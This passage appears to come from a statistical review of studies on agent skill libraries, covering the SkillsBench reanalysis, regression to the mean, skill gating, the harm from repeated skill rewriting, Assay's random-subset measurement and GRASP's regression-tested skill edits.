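Take a cell in which the agent failed all three runs without skills and passed all three with them. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs get the label "without skills". In 10 of them, that group contains two or three of the passes, so the cell counts as a loss. Averaged over all the shuffles, this cell adds half a loss to the total.

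If skills had no effect in any cell, the data would contain about 328 losses and 333 gains on average. The real data contain 169 losses and 547 gains, so skills had an effect, and it was mostly positive. The number of losses alone is not evidence of harm, because skills with no effect would have produced almost twice as many.

But this doesn't prove that skills are harmless. As Zhang and Long point out, many helpful skills and a few harmful ones would also produce fewer than 328 losses. The comparison is so lenient because gains raise the number of losses expected from chance. In the example above, a cell in which skills turned three failures into three successes is as clear a gain as the data can show, yet it adds half a loss to the expected number. The more skills help in some cells, the more real losses there can be in others without the total exceeding that number.

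Zhang and Long therefore also tested each task separately. They shuffled the labels within each of a task's cells 100,000 times and counted how often the average change was at least as large as the real one. They then corrected for testing 83 tasks, using a method that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Skills had a significant effect on 26 tasks, all of them gains. None of the 17 net losses was significant, and the smallest *p*-value among them was 0.15 even before the correction. The exam-scheduling task had the largest average loss, 13.6 points, but only three of its cells had a loss, while one had a gain and seven had no change.

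Several losses also did not recur in other data. Thirteen of the 17 tasks with losses occur in both batches of runs, and on eight of them skills helped in one batch and hurt in the other. On a task about clustering clouds on Mars, the average change with skills was +38.1 points in one batch and −28.2 in the other, although the skill files were identical.

Chance may not fully explain the results on the Mars task. Its skill recommends a custom distance function that took 1.67 seconds per round in a test, while the reference solution took 0.027 seconds. At those speeds, the task's full search would take about 24 minutes instead of 23 seconds. The earlier batch left out runs that exceeded their time limit, and the later batch kept them. If the skill made some agents run out of time, those failures would be missing from the earlier batch. Zhang and Long did not check whether the agents followed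 this advice, but in the later batch as a whole, 9.0% of runs with skills exceeded the limit, compared with 7.1% of runs without.

### How large a loss the test could detect

A test with so few runs can easily miss real harm. Suppose every configuration passes a task half the time, and each of the 18 configurations has three runs per condition. The standard error of the task's average change, which is the typical size of its random variation, is then

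√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 54) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the 5% level in a one-sided test, the loss has to be about 2.5 times as large:

(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.096 ≈ 0.24

By the same calculation, the test would miss a loss of 20 points about one time in three, and a loss of 10 points nearly three times in four. With ten runs per condition, the detectable loss falls to about 13 points. Zhang and Long give these figures as a rough planning guide. The figures would be higher with a correction for testing many tasks.

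By the same formula, confirming the largest published loss, 7.4 points, would take about 32 runs per condition in each configuration, or more than 1,100 runs of a single task in total. Results vary less on tasks that agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail, so those tasks need fewer runs. With three runs per condition in one configuration, the standard error is 41 points, so a developer who tries a skill three times on one task can learn very little about whether it does harm.

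An average over many tasks is much easier to measure. But Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference on their 500 tasks takes about nine complete runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

A test too small to detect whether a skill changes an agent's success rate may still show that it increases token use. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) compared nine automatically optimised skills with the starting skill on three benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For seven of the nine, the change in success was smaller than the gap between the starting skill's best and worst runs. The other two lowered success by 11.1 and 7.4 points on a benchmark where that gap was 5.6 points. But with eight of the nine skills, the agent read more tokens in every run than in any run with the starting skill.

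### Losses that shrink on other runs

Treating the worst results as typical exaggerates the harm. A cell gets onto a list of losses partly because the skill is unsuitable and partly because the runs without it were lucky or the runs with it were unlucky. That luck is unlikely to repeat, so a second set of runs usually shows a smaller loss. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Zhang and Long measured it in the 1,202 cells that had at least two runs per condition. They randomly set aside one run per condition, used the remaining runs to select cells, and then checked the runs they had set aside. They repeated the random split 2,000 times, using only runs from the existing records.

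| Cells selected for | Average change in the runs used to select them | Average change in the runs set aside (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A loss with skills | −56.2 points | −9.9 points (−16.8 to −2.7) |
| A score of at least 0.8 without skills | −16.1 points | −0.5 points (−4.0 to +3.1) |

In the cells selected for a loss, more than four fifths of the apparent damage disappeared. The remaining effect was still clearly negative, while the average over all cells was a gain of 18.7 points. That remaining loss is the best evidence in the reanalysis that some of the losses are real, even though no single task showed a significant one. It doesn't prove that the skills' advice caused them, because a temporary server failure could have spoiled several runs of the same condition, including the one set aside.

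The other row of the table covers tasks that the agents usually solved without skills. Skills seemed to lower scores on these tasks by 16.1 points, but almost none of this loss remained in the held-out runs. An average close to zero can still combine gains in some cells with losses in others.

### When a selection rule gets credit for luck

One way to avoid harm is to withhold a skill from an agent that already does well without it. For example, a rule might load the skill only if the agent's average score without it is below 0.8. With three pass-or-fail runs, that rule withholds the skill only if the agent passed all three.

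Suppose the agent's true chance of passing is 0.7 with or without the skill, so the rule can't make any difference. The chance of three passes in a row is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

If a researcher tests the rule on the recorded runs, then in those 34% of cases the rule skips the skill and receives the recorded score of 1.0. In all other cases it loads the skill and scores 0.7 on average. The rule therefore appears to gain

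0.34 × (1.0 − 0.7) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points, all of it from luck. The error is to use the same three runs both to make the decision and to score it.

To test several such rules, or *gates*, Zhang and Long replayed the recorded runs, replayed them again with the labels shuffled, and scored each decision on runs that had not been used to make it. Two of the gates used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict a skill's effect from the no-skill score, the harness and features of the skill files. The table shows each gate's gain, in points, over always loading the skill.

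| Gate | Replay | Replay with shuffled labels | Runs set aside (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the skill if the no-skill score is at least 0.8 | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) |
| Forest that seeks the largest gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.9) |
| Forest that also avoids likely losses | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 (−1.3 to +0.7) |
| Choose whichever condition scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.2) |

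The top three gates gained 2 to 3 points in the replay, but none had a significant effect on the held-out runs. They gained even more when the labels were shuffled, although shuffling left no skill effect to exploit. This is probably because skipping a useful skill no longer lowered the score. Choosing the better-scoring condition did the most harm on the held-out runs because it skipped skills whose benefit had not yet shown in one or two runs.

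The forests also predicted losses less well than they seemed to. Given one cell with a loss and one without, the forest with all the features ranked the losing cell as riskier 88% of the time. Checking only whether the agent had ever scored above zero without skills achieved 83%, because that rules out the cells where a loss is impossible. Among the remaining cells, the forest ranked pairs correctly 52% of the time on tasks it had not trained on, barely better than chance.

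Zhang and Long tested only a few fixed designs with very little data per cell, so a gate that draws on separate and more extensive measurements might still do better. Their results do show that anyone who proposes a gate should score it on other runs and check that its advantage disappears when the labels are shuffled.

### Grading rules that only the skills disclosed

The SkillsBench figures have another problem besides chance. Zhang and Long compared the prompts, skills and graders, and found three tasks where the grader relied on a rule or definition that was in the skill but not in the prompt.

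One task asks for an earthquake's distance from a plate boundary, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three ways. All three picked out the same earthquake, but only one answer passed:

- shortest path over the globe: 3,552.98 km
- Web Mercator map projection: 4,152.56 km
- the projection named in the skill: 3,878.27 km

The prompt doesn't mention a projection, so an agent without the skill is unlikely to choose the right one. Li and colleagues describe a failed run that gave 3,562 km and attribute the error to a wrong coordinate on the plate boundary. That answer is within 10 km of the shortest distance over the globe, so the agent more likely measured the distance in the usual way and didn't know which projection the grader used.

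Another task asks for formulas in a spreadsheet, but the grader reads only the results stored with them. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with the same 143 formulas. The workbook without stored results passed three of six tests, and the one with them passed all six. The accompanying skill includes an instruction to recalculate the workbook before saving, which is good practice and happens to satisfy the grader. In the third task, about flood risk, the skill defines which water level counts as a flood, but the prompt doesn't.

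Skills raised the average score on these three tasks from 5.0% to 79.6%. The tasks make up only 4% of the cells but account for 18% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points, so most of the gain comes from other tasks. Zhang and Long wrote prompts that state the missing rules but didn't run agents on them, so nobody knows how much skills would help on these three tasks if the prompts included those rules.

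Some baseline runs also included skills. OpenHands, the harness in most of the configurations, has 48 built-in skills. In a sample of its prompts, the benchmark's maintainers found these skills listed in 155 of 184 runs with task skills and in four of six runs without. When the baseline includes the built-in skills, the comparison measures the effect of adding a few skills to 48 others, which may differ from the effect of adding them to a prompt with none.

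### A loss in 16 out of 16 evaluations

Repetition can also confirm a loss. The asyncio-patterns skill, for instance, lowered scores in all four configurations that Han and colleagues tested. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a larger example in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They asked six models to find problems in expert skills and improve the skills, 30 times in a row. Each model saw only the latest version of the skill and a one-sentence topic, with no tasks, test results or other feedback. Each model then worked on SkillsBench with its rewritten skills, using one skill per task.

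A single rewrite lowered the average pass rate by 7.1 points, and 30 rewrites lowered it from 40.2% to 25.7%. All six models did worse with the final version than with the original.

These figures come from one run per task, so Guo and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation for two models. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 39.9% with the original skills and 26.7% with the rewritten ones, and it did worse with the rewritten skills in all 16 evaluations. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen about once in 65,000 times. The stronger GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 52.9% with the original skills and 40.2% with the rewritten ones, and it did worse with the rewritten skills in all four of its evaluations. That would happen by chance about once in 16 times, but the average loss was nearly as large as Luna's.

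Luna's original single evaluation also overstated its loss, showing 23.0 points when the average over 16 evaluations was 13.2. With either version of the skills, Luna's pass rate typically varied by about four points from one evaluation to the next.

More attempts did not make up for the loss. In 16 tries per task, Luna solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the rewritten ones. The reverse was true for only two tasks.

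This comparison is with the original skill, not with performance without a skill, so the SkillsBench loss may mean only that the skill stopped helping. Two sets of single-answer questions included the no-skill baseline. On logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% with no skill. On this evidence, repeated rewriting mostly removes a good skill's benefit, and any further harm is small.

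Skills that agents wrote from scratch scored below the no-skill baseline on SkillsBench, by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three configurations Li and colleagues tested. But the text of these skills explains only part of the loss. In 10 of 12 run records the researchers examined from two of the configurations, the agent never opened the new skills. In the third configuration, the agent wrote the skill and solved the task in the same container, and on one task it was still writing the skill when the record ended. The clearest case of bad advice was a skill that treated the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre interpretation too.

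### What the rewriting removed

Guo and colleagues split the original skills into 6,605 items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, to find out what the rewritten skills had lost. They also had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. If none of the ten contained an item, the model was unlikely to supply it without the expert.

The models mostly kept what they could have written themselves. On average across SkillsBench and the two question sets, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of a model's own skills remained after the 30 rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. A language model judged which items remained, and two other judges found similar gaps in a sample. The lost items included the specific commands, settings and exceptions that make an expert's skill useful.

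The researchers then put lost items back into the rewritten skills. They did the same on τ²-bench, where an agent calls tools to serve airline or shop customers and follows a written policy instead of a skill. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Text given to the agent | SkillsBench, six models | τ²-bench, GPT-5.6-Luna | τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
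| After 30 rewrites | 25.7 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| With lost items that the model never wrote itself | 34.5 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| With the other lost items | 30.1 | 23.2 | 19.5 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that only the expert had supplied recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, twice as much as restoring the other items. Restoring everything recovered 10.2 points.

Part of this advantage may come from the amount of text. The published loss rates imply that for Luna, the expert-only group contained about 2,480 lost items and the other group about 1,640. But in repeated runs, Luna recovered 10.4 points from the expert-only items and 3.2 from the others, which is more than three times as many points from about 1.5 times as many items. Guo and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of words from the original skills. Removing expert-only items lowered two models' scores by an average of 4.6 points,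 while removing other items raised them by 0.6. That experiment used one run per task, so the difference is not much larger than ordinary variation.

The τ²-bench results are the closest to tool calling and show the largest losses. A service policy contains rules that the agent can't guess, such as which bookings a customer may cancel. An agent that no longer has those rules may make a valid call to cancel a booking even when the airline's policy forbids it.

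## Measuring each skill by leaving it out at random

An agent's pass rate with a skill library shows whether the library helps overall, but not which skills do harm. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures each skill's effect with Assay, which runs the agent with random subsets of the library and compares the runs that included a skill with those that didn't. For each new task, Assay then hides the skills it predicts will hurt. Seven models did better on everyday-app tasks with Assay than without skills. The paper's explanation is that most skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

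### Why removing one skill at a time can mislead

Removing one skill and running the agent again doesn't show what that skill contributes if another skill does the same job. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its tasks without skills, and skills A and B both tell it to read every page of a long list. With either skill or both, it passes 80%. Removing just one leaves the pass rate at 80% because the other is still there. Both skills therefore look worthless, even though deleting both would lower the pass rate by 30 percentage points.

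Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, found such a pair among the instructions in one spreadsheet skill. For a skill for answering questions about documents, they also added up the effects of removing each instruction on its own. The sum was 87.5 points, but the instructions together had raised the score by only 19.8. Such sums are very noisy, though, and for two of the four skills tested, the 95% interval included the correct total.

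Skills that work individually can also cause harm when combined. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write its own skills for Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row. One skill correctly found winning moves, but the script that combined the skills responded to the opponent's threats first, so the agent missed all 20 of its chances to win in one move. Its games followed only four different move sequences, so the 20 misses were repetitions of one flaw, but testing the skills separately would not have found it.

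### Random subsets and one score worked by hand

Assay needs a skill library and some development tasks, which play no part in learning the skills or in the final test. It draws a random subset of the library, including each skill with a probability of 0.4, and runs the agent with that subset on every development task. Wang and colleagues used 12 subsets and 15 tasks. The score of skill j on task i is

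C(j, i) = pass rate on task i with skill j − pass rate on task i without it

In an invented example, a skill tells the agent to check the response to every change it makes, and the task only reads data. Five of the 12 subsets contain the skill.

| Subsets | Results | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with the skill | pass, fail, fail, pass, fail | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 7 without it | pass, pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, pass | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |

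The score is 0.40 − 0.71 = −0.31, which suggests that the skill does harm. But a pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the score can be as high as

¼ × (1/5 + 1/7) ≈ 0.086

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.29, so the score is about one standard error below zero. If one more of the five runs with the skill had passed, the score would have been −0.11. By chance, about one skill in 12 appears in two or fewer subsets, which raises the maximum standard error for those skills to at least 0.39.

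Random subsets solve the problem of skills A and B because each sometimes appears without the other. B is missing from 60% of the subsets, so A's average effect is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. Random subsets also need fewer runs, because each run provides evidence about every skill. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, calculate that removing m parts one at a time takes (m + 1)/2 times as many runs as using random subsets for the same precision, when each part has an even chance of inclusion. For GPT-5.1's library of 103 skills, that would be 52 times as many.

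The scores have two limitations. A random subset of that library holds about 41 skills, but the agent sees nearly the whole library in the final test, where a skill that helped in the measurement may be redundant. Also, 12 runs on one task are too few to separate the effects of 103 skills. Two skills that happen to fall into the same subsets get the same score, even if only one of them matters.

### Splitting, retiring and masking skills

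Assay summarises each skill by its average score over the 15 tasks and by its range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. It then changes the library in three steps:

1. **Split.** If a skill's range is at least 0.40, the model rewrites it as two versions, each with a condition for when it applies. The new pair stays only if it passes an acceptance gate on the development tasks. At most 15 skills go through this step.
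2. **Retire.** Assay removes skills whose average score lies between −0.10 and 0.10.
3. **Merge.** Among nearly identical skills, it keeps the one with the highest average.

Splitting comes first because a skill that helps on half the tasks and hurts on the other half can have an average effect of zero, and step 2 would then delete it.

One of the 13 splits for GPT-5.1 divided a rule to loop through every page of results into two versions. The first applies when the agent compares products or scans messages. The second tells the agent not to loop when the user wants a specific known item. Assay also adds five hand-written templates to every library and never removes them, and one tells the agent always to fetch every page. The agent may therefore see contradictory instructions when making a targeted purchase.

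The last stage, *per-task masking*, happens when a new task arrives. Assay finds the eight development tasks whose wording is closest in meaning and predicts each skill's effect as a weighted average of its scores on them:

Ĉ(j, t) = Σ wᵢ C(j, i)

Here t is the new task, and the weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(5 × similarity) and add up to 1. A development task with a similarity of 0.6 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one with 0.4. Assay hides every unprotected skill with a predicted effect below −0.10, but if fewer than 30 skills would remain, it shows the full library.

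Some published figures don't fit these rules. Wang and colleagues list 100 skills with averages in the retirement range, yet their masking figures imply that about 104 skills were still in the library during the test. On the hard AppWorld tasks, Assay hid an average of 5.5 skills on 329 tasks and fell back to the full library on the other 88. Under the stated rule, each fallback would have required hiding more than 70 skills. Anyone using the method would do better to check the released code than to rely on the description.

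### A Spotify rule in a shopping task

In the main example, the user asks for a coffee grinder from Amazon that fits a 6.3 by 6.3 inch space and comes from a seller rated at least 4.5. Without skills, the agent failed to enforce the size limit. It failed again with the full skill library, which Wang and colleagues attribute to two irrelevant rules, one about verifying playback on Spotify and the other about checking the side effects of calls. When Assay hid these two rules, the agent succeeded.

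This is not a regression, because the agent had already failed without any skills. A single successful run also can't show that the Spotify rule was the cause. The rule's average score was −0.067, but the standard error of an average over 15 tasks can be as high as 0.29/√15 ≈ 0.075.

The prediction may also have relied on quite different tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), AppWorld's development set has no tasks that need Amazon or Gmail. That is hard to reconcile with the split page-loop rule, whose conditions mention products, emails and "previously used sellers".

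### Results on AppWorld and τ-bench

On AppWorld, the agent writes short Python programs that call the apps' functions. It has at most 40 steps, so it can fail by using them up on needless calls. On the retail part of τ-bench, the agent serves a shop's customers through function calls, with a language model playing the customer. The final database must match the expected one exactly. The table shows pass rates in percent, first without skills and then with Assay.

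| Model | AppWorld, normal (168 tasks) | AppWorld, hard (417 tasks) | τ-bench retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9 → 77.4 | 52.5 → 66.4 | 62.6 → 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1 → 83.3 | 47.0 → 69.3 | 63.9 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 → 75.6 | 50.4 → 64.0 | 68.0 → 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 → 71.4 | 30.2 → 41.0 | 60.3 → 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1 → 88.7 | 81.1 → 85.4 | 73.9 → 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 → 89.3 | 70.3 → 75.3 | 73.0 → 73.0 |
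| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 → 81.0 | 49.4 → 54.9 | 65.2 → 73.9 |

All 14 AppWorld comparisons favour Assay, so Assay as a whole very probably helps. Part of GPT-4o's gain on the normal tasks comes from a difference in model versions, because its no-skill score is from an older release.

The most relevant result for harm comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that an unrepaired library from ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) lowered GPT-5.1's pass rate on AppWorld's hard tasks from 52.5% to 49.9%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, designed ACE to extract lessons from an agent's attempts and add them to a growing list. They reported gains for every model they tried on AppWorld, including a rise from 61.9% to 67.3% for GPT-5.1 on the normal tasks.

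That is a difference of 11 tasks out of 417, which could be chance, but other researchers have measured much larger losses with ACE. In *ACCORD* (2026), GPT-5-mini's score on the hard tasks fell from 42.0% to 7.1% with a version of ACE that keeps updating its list during the test. Pham and colleagues ran ACE three times on the same AppWorld training tasks in different orders, using Qwen3.8-27B. The agent scored 78.4 without lessons. One of the three resulting lists raised its score to 82.5, and the other two lowered it to 58.9 and 30.0.

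GPT-5.1's score of 66.4% with Assay is inconsistent with its pass rates at three levels of difficulty, which Wang and colleagues report as 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3%. An overall rate can't be lower than all of its parts. Other rows of the same breakdown imply that the levels contain 72, 150 and 195 tasks, which would give an overall rate of 73.4%. One of the figures must be wrong, but both overall rates are well above 52.5%.

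On τ-bench, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, and the cause is unknown. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to high competence without skills, but GPT-5.1 had the second-lowest starting score, and GPT-5.4 had the highest and still gained 7 points. They also suggest that GPT-5.1's skills transferred poorly because they came from AppWorld. This contradicts their set-up, in which each model learned a separate τ-bench library from 500 training tasks.

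### What the ablation credits, and the five templates

Wang and colleagues added the parts of Assay one at a time for GPT-5.1 on the normal AppWorld tasks.

| Configuration | Pass rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 61.9% | |
| Five hand-written templates | 67.9% | +6.0 |
| Restructured library added | 69.9% | +2.0 |
| Per-task masking added | 77.4% | +7.5 |

Masking contributed the most, about 13 of the 168 tasks. But the templates account for 6.0 of the 15.5 points, and they don't involve measuring skills. The researchers wrote them from the benchmark's documentation and from failures on training tasks. They cover paging through lists, inspecting data before acting on it, checking an answer before submitting it, logging in, and identifying a person across apps. With these five templates, the agent scored slightly higher than the 67.3% reported for a whole ACE library.

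The ablation has no row for the learned library on its own, so the two points in the third row could come from restructuring the skills or just from adding them. The paper gives no such breakdown for the hard tasks, the other models or τ-bench, where the templates are checklists drawn from the shop's policy.

The starting score is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues break down the no-skill results by difficulty and by similarity to the development tasks, and both breakdowns imply 110 passes, or 65.5%. The reported 61.9% probably comes from the ACE paper, which gives the same figure. With 65.5% as the baseline, the total gain shrinks to 11.9 points and the templates' part to 2.4. Depending on the baseline, the templates would account for between a fifth and two fifths of the gain, and masking for between half and two thirds.

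In a control that supports masking, hiding the skills with the *highest* predicted effects instead lowered performance by 4.7 points. If that drop is relative to ordinary masking on the same 168 tasks, the reversed version scored about 72.7%, still higher than the 69.9% without masking. In that case, part of the benefit might come from chance or from a shorter prompt. Hiding the same number of skills at random would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

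If Assay works by carrying over evidence from similar tasks, its gains should be largest for the tasks with the greatest similarity. In four groups of 42 tasks each, ordered from least to most similar, the gains over no skills were 4.8, 19.0, 16.7 and 7.1 points. The small gain in the least similar group fits this explanation, but the 7.1-point gain in the most similar group doesn't. The groups are too small to show whether the explanation is right.

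### Do most skills help some tasks and hurt others?

Wang and colleagues report that over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills had a range of at least 0.40, and they conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a rule to match names in notes to contacts before requesting payments scored +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks that used a single app, with an average of −0.03. Another rule, to check the response to each repeated change, ranged from +0.71 on tasks with many changes to −0.23 on tasks that only read data.

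But a skill with no effect would also seem to help on some tasks and hurt on others. The highest and lowest of 15 random scores typically lie about 3.5 standard errors apart. With a standard error of 0.29, that is a range of about 1.0. The two example rules have ranges of 1.17 and 0.94. This calculation assumes the noisiest case, where the agent passes each task about half the time. Tasks that it always passes or always fails add no noise. Wang and colleagues call seven of the 15 tasks the most informative. Even if only those seven varied, a typical range would be nearly 0.8.

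Their statistical appendix confirms the problem by showing that a skill with no effect exceeds the 0.40 threshold almost 100% of the time. The finding that over 90% of skills exceed it is therefore no evidence that their effects vary. The appendix also gives a single score only a 38.5% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30. Wang and colleagues therefore base their claim on six other checks, but most of these reuse the same noisy scores.

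| Check | Reported result | Would pure noise produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assay hides different skills on different tasks | 96% of hidden skills are hidden only on some tasks | Yes, because random scores also differ between tasks |
| Hidden skills score lower than the rest | Average gap of 0.147 | Yes, because Assay hides skills for having low scores |
| A skill's average and predicted effect can have opposite signs | +0.007 and −0.107 for one skill | Yes, in many skills |
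| The two versions of a split skill score differently | At least 0.05 apart in 7 of 13 pairs | Probably, because the difference is small compared with the noise |
| Scores keep their sign when the 12 subsets are resampled | 70–71% of the time | Yes, about 75% of the time |
| Hiding the highest-scoring skills lowers success | −4.7 points | Not reliably |

In the resampling check, scores scatter around the original score, so even a score that is pure noise keeps its sign about three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues compare their result with 50%, which would make sense if the scores scattered around zero. Because they scatter around the original score, it also means little that 97.2% of the masking decisions held at the median of the resamples. Under the stricter test of a 95% interval, only 4.2% of the 287 decisions held, or about 12.

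Of the six, only the reversed masking tests the scores against new results. The claim may still be true, but showing it would take more data. One could score the skills with half of the subsets and check whether the other half shows the same reversals, or shuffle the labels, as Zhang and Long did with SkillsBench.

### The cost, and measuring skills in groups

The measurement takes 180 runs per model (12 subsets × 15 tasks), not counting the runs needed to test the split skills. According to the appendix, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 would rise to 80% with 30 subsets and 98% with 50. Using 30 or 50 subsets would take 450 or 750 runs per model.

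A developer has to measure skills separately for each model, because a score describes how one model responds to a skill's text. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same skill made one Qwen3 model call tools it should have left alone and made another better at declining to call tools. In Assay, each model learned its own AppWorld library of between 71 and 126 skills, and measuring all seven models took 1,260 runs per benchmark. Large changes to a library can also make old scores unreliable, because each score is an average over the other skills that were present.

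Pham and colleagues measure lessons in groups to save runs, since a single lesson rarely changes success by more than the noise. Their method clusters an agent's lessons by topic into eight blocks, includes each block in a random half of the practice runs, and keeps the blocks with a positive average effect. Across 11 settings with ACE libraries, the agents averaged 54.4 without lessons, 51.2 with the whole library and 61.9 with the selected blocks. Building three libraries and choosing the best option on fresh practice tasks raised the average to 67.2.

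This method removes lessons based on their average effect, a measure that Wang and colleagues believe misses most harm. The method's success shows that some harm is large enough to appear in the average. One harmful block contained a rule telling the agent always to pass a non-empty answer in the call that ends every AppWorld task, but many tasks expect no answer. On those tasks, Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer 69.0% of the time with such rules in the prompt and 37.5% without them. ACE's own reviewing step had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

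## Admitting a skill only after a regression test

Assay hides harmful skills after they have entered a library, whereas *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests each change before admitting it. It reruns earlier tasks with the changed library and accepts the change only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks. With this test, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on medical-record tasks rose from 40.6% to 88.8%, while the same skill-writing procedure without the test reached 63.5% at best. But the test is noisy, and it protects only tasks that resemble the ones it reruns.

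### How GRASP tests an edit

In the main benchmark, MedAgentBench, the agent looks up laboratory results and orders drugs on a server of patient records, using requests in FHIR, a standard format for health data. To pass, it must give the exact expected answer and leave the server in the expected state. The scores therefore measure whether the agent operates the software correctly, not whether patients would be better off. Moll and colleagues warn that the opioid drug codes listed in one learned skill come from the benchmark's test data and are not a guide to real prescribing.

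Another skill corrects a wrong argument value. Tasks identify patients by a record number such as S0789363, but most requests need the server's internal ID. Without the skill, an agent may put the record number straight into a search for test results. The skill's instructions are to look up the patient first, read the ID from the reply and use that ID from then on.

GRASP (Gated Regression-Aware Skill Proposer) starts with an empty library and holds at most ten skills. It updates the library as follows:

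1. The agent attempts a batch of 48 development tasks. A model labels each failure by its cause, for example "date filter omitted" instead of just "wrong answer", and groups failures with the same label.
2. The model drafts up to four edits, starting with the largest groups. Each edit adds, changes or removes a skill.
3. GRASP assembles a *probe* of up to 36 tasks from earlier batches. The agent failed half of them and passed the other half when it first ran them.
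4. The agent reruns the probe with the current library and then with each edited version.
5. GRASP applies the highest-scoring edit that meets two conditions, or none if no edit does.

Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that pass with the edited library, and R the number of previously passed tasks that fail. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. The conditions are

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0  and  R ≤ R₀

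The first requires a net improvement. The second, the *regression limit*, rejects any edit that leaves more previously passed tasks failing than the current library does. Malformed calls that cause a regression count double in the score but not in the limit.

HiSME's filter, by contrast, relies on a model's opinion of what each skill did.

### One accepted edit and one rejected edit

Suppose edit A adds an instruction to look up the patient's ID first, and edit B adds one to limit every search to the last 24 hours. Edit B suits many of the failed tasks but hides older results that other tasks need.

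| Library | Failed before, pass now | Passed before, fail now | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 | | |
| With edit A | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 5 − 0 = 5 | Accept |
| With edit B | 12 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 9 − 2 = 7 | Reject |

Edit B has the higher total score, so a rule based only on that score would choose it. The regression limit rejects it because four previously passed tasks now fail instead of two.

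The limit is on the number of failures, whichever tasks they are. If edit A repaired both tasks that fail with the current library but broke two others, R would still be 2. If any previously passed task fails with the winning edit, GRASP asks the model for a narrower version and uses that version only if it scores higher and meets the limit.

### Results on medical-record tasks

Moll and colleagues compared GRASP with five methods that add text without testing each addition. Sequential memory appends a note after every failure, and batch memory does so once per batch. ExpeL extracts rules by comparing failed and successful attempts, Evo-MedAgent retrieves past cases and rules, and SkillX builds skills from successes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across five complete training runs for the first two models and three for the others.

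| Model | No skills | GRASP | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6 ± 3.9 | 88.8 ± 5.8 | Evo-MedAgent, 67.8 ± 14.1 | Batch memory, 34.4 ± 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7 ± 2.1 | 70.0 ± 5.5 | SkillX, 55.9 ± 2.8 | Sequential memory, 35.0 ± 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2 ± 1.5 | 71.4 ± 1.8 | Evo-MedAgent, 55.2 ± 1.8 | Batch memory, 39.6 ± 22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5 ± 0.5 | 84.9 ± 0.9 | Batch memory, 47.4 ± 9.5 | SkillX, 38.5 ± 13.1 |
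| GPT-5.4 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 10.4 | Sequential memory, 47.4 ± 5.0 | ExpeL, 43.8 ± 1.6 |

GRASP's gains are far larger than the variation between runs. The other methods' losses are less certain. Of their 25 results, 12 were below the no-skill score, but seven of those were within 1.5 points of it. GPT-4.1 lost 7.0 points with SkillX, but its three runs varied so much that this is less than one standard error. DeepSeek's loss of 12.7 points with sequential memory is about 1.7 standard errors. The clearest loss is DeepSeek's with batch memory, which scored 37.8 ± 6.4, about three standard errors below the agent without skills.

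All the methods also restored the version that scored best on a separate validation set, so the competing methods had some protection against bad updates. But choosing among whole versions evidently didn't prevent every loss.

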